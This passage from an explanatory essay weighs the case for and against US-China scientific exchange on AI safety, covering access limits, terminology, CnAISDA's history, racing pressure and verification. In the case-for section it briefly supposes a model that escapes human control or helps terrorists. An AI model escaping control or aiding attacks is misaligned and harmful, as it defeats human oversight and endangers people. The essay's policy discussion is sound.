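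Company policies matter more for the strongest models. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in mainland China, and in September 2025 Anthropic also excluded companies controlled by Chinese organisations, wherever they operate. Some Chinese research still uses these models. Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, compared SafeWork-R1 with Claude and GPT-4o, but researchers can't study a model's activations by comparing answers.

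Language has become a smaller obstacle because translation software is good and most experiments are published in English. The remaining problems are mostly with terminology. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people. The US government now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, and the White House said China had agreed to do the same, although the Chinese statement didn't mention this. A Chinese engineer who received a warning about a "super intelligence incident" over the new channel might reasonably ask whether it concerned a chatbot or a system far more capable than people.

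### The case for exchange

Supporters of exchange point out that a model that escapes human control or helps terrorists would endanger both China and the United States, whichever country built it. Analysts who spoke to ABC News for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) agreed that the two countries share an interest in preventing such a catastrophe but disagreed about how likely it is.

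The history of CnAISDA is some evidence that exchange can change what people work on. Singer and colleagues trace it to a small group of Chinese scientists who became concerned about AI safety in the late 2010s. Invitations to the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and signatures on an international statement about extinction risk then helped make the subject respectable in Chinese policy, though no treaty required this. It is less clear that exchange made any Chinese model safer, because the same study found that China's international activity had not yet led to substantial domestic safety rules.

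Exchange might also reduce the pressure to race. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. A company with that worry will find it easier to stay cautious if it can check what its rivals are doing. Meetings alone won't make that possible, so supporters of exchange should care more about verification and shared tests than the number of dialogues.

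### The case against

Critics' first concern is competitive advantage. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. On this view, even a safety technique could help a rival if it made the rival's models more reliable in military or commercial use.

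This worry is a weak reason to oppose replicating published work on open models. If such replication ended, Western researchers would also lose a large group of people able to find their mistakes.

The other worry is that a government can gain a reputation for responsibility by sending respected scientists to international meetings, without restricting its own developers. Singer and colleagues think the Chinese leadership backed CnAISDA largely because it wanted a place in global discussions. The same suspicion can apply to the US government. Trump agreed to an incident channel in September while saying he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

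Scientists aren't responsible for their governments' motives, and some in CnAISDA have warned about catastrophic risks for years. But foreign partners can ask for something in return for the recognition they give. For example, if CAICT started naming the models in its safety tests, and American developers gave outside testers enough access to publish comparable results, the meetings would have produced something that either side could check.
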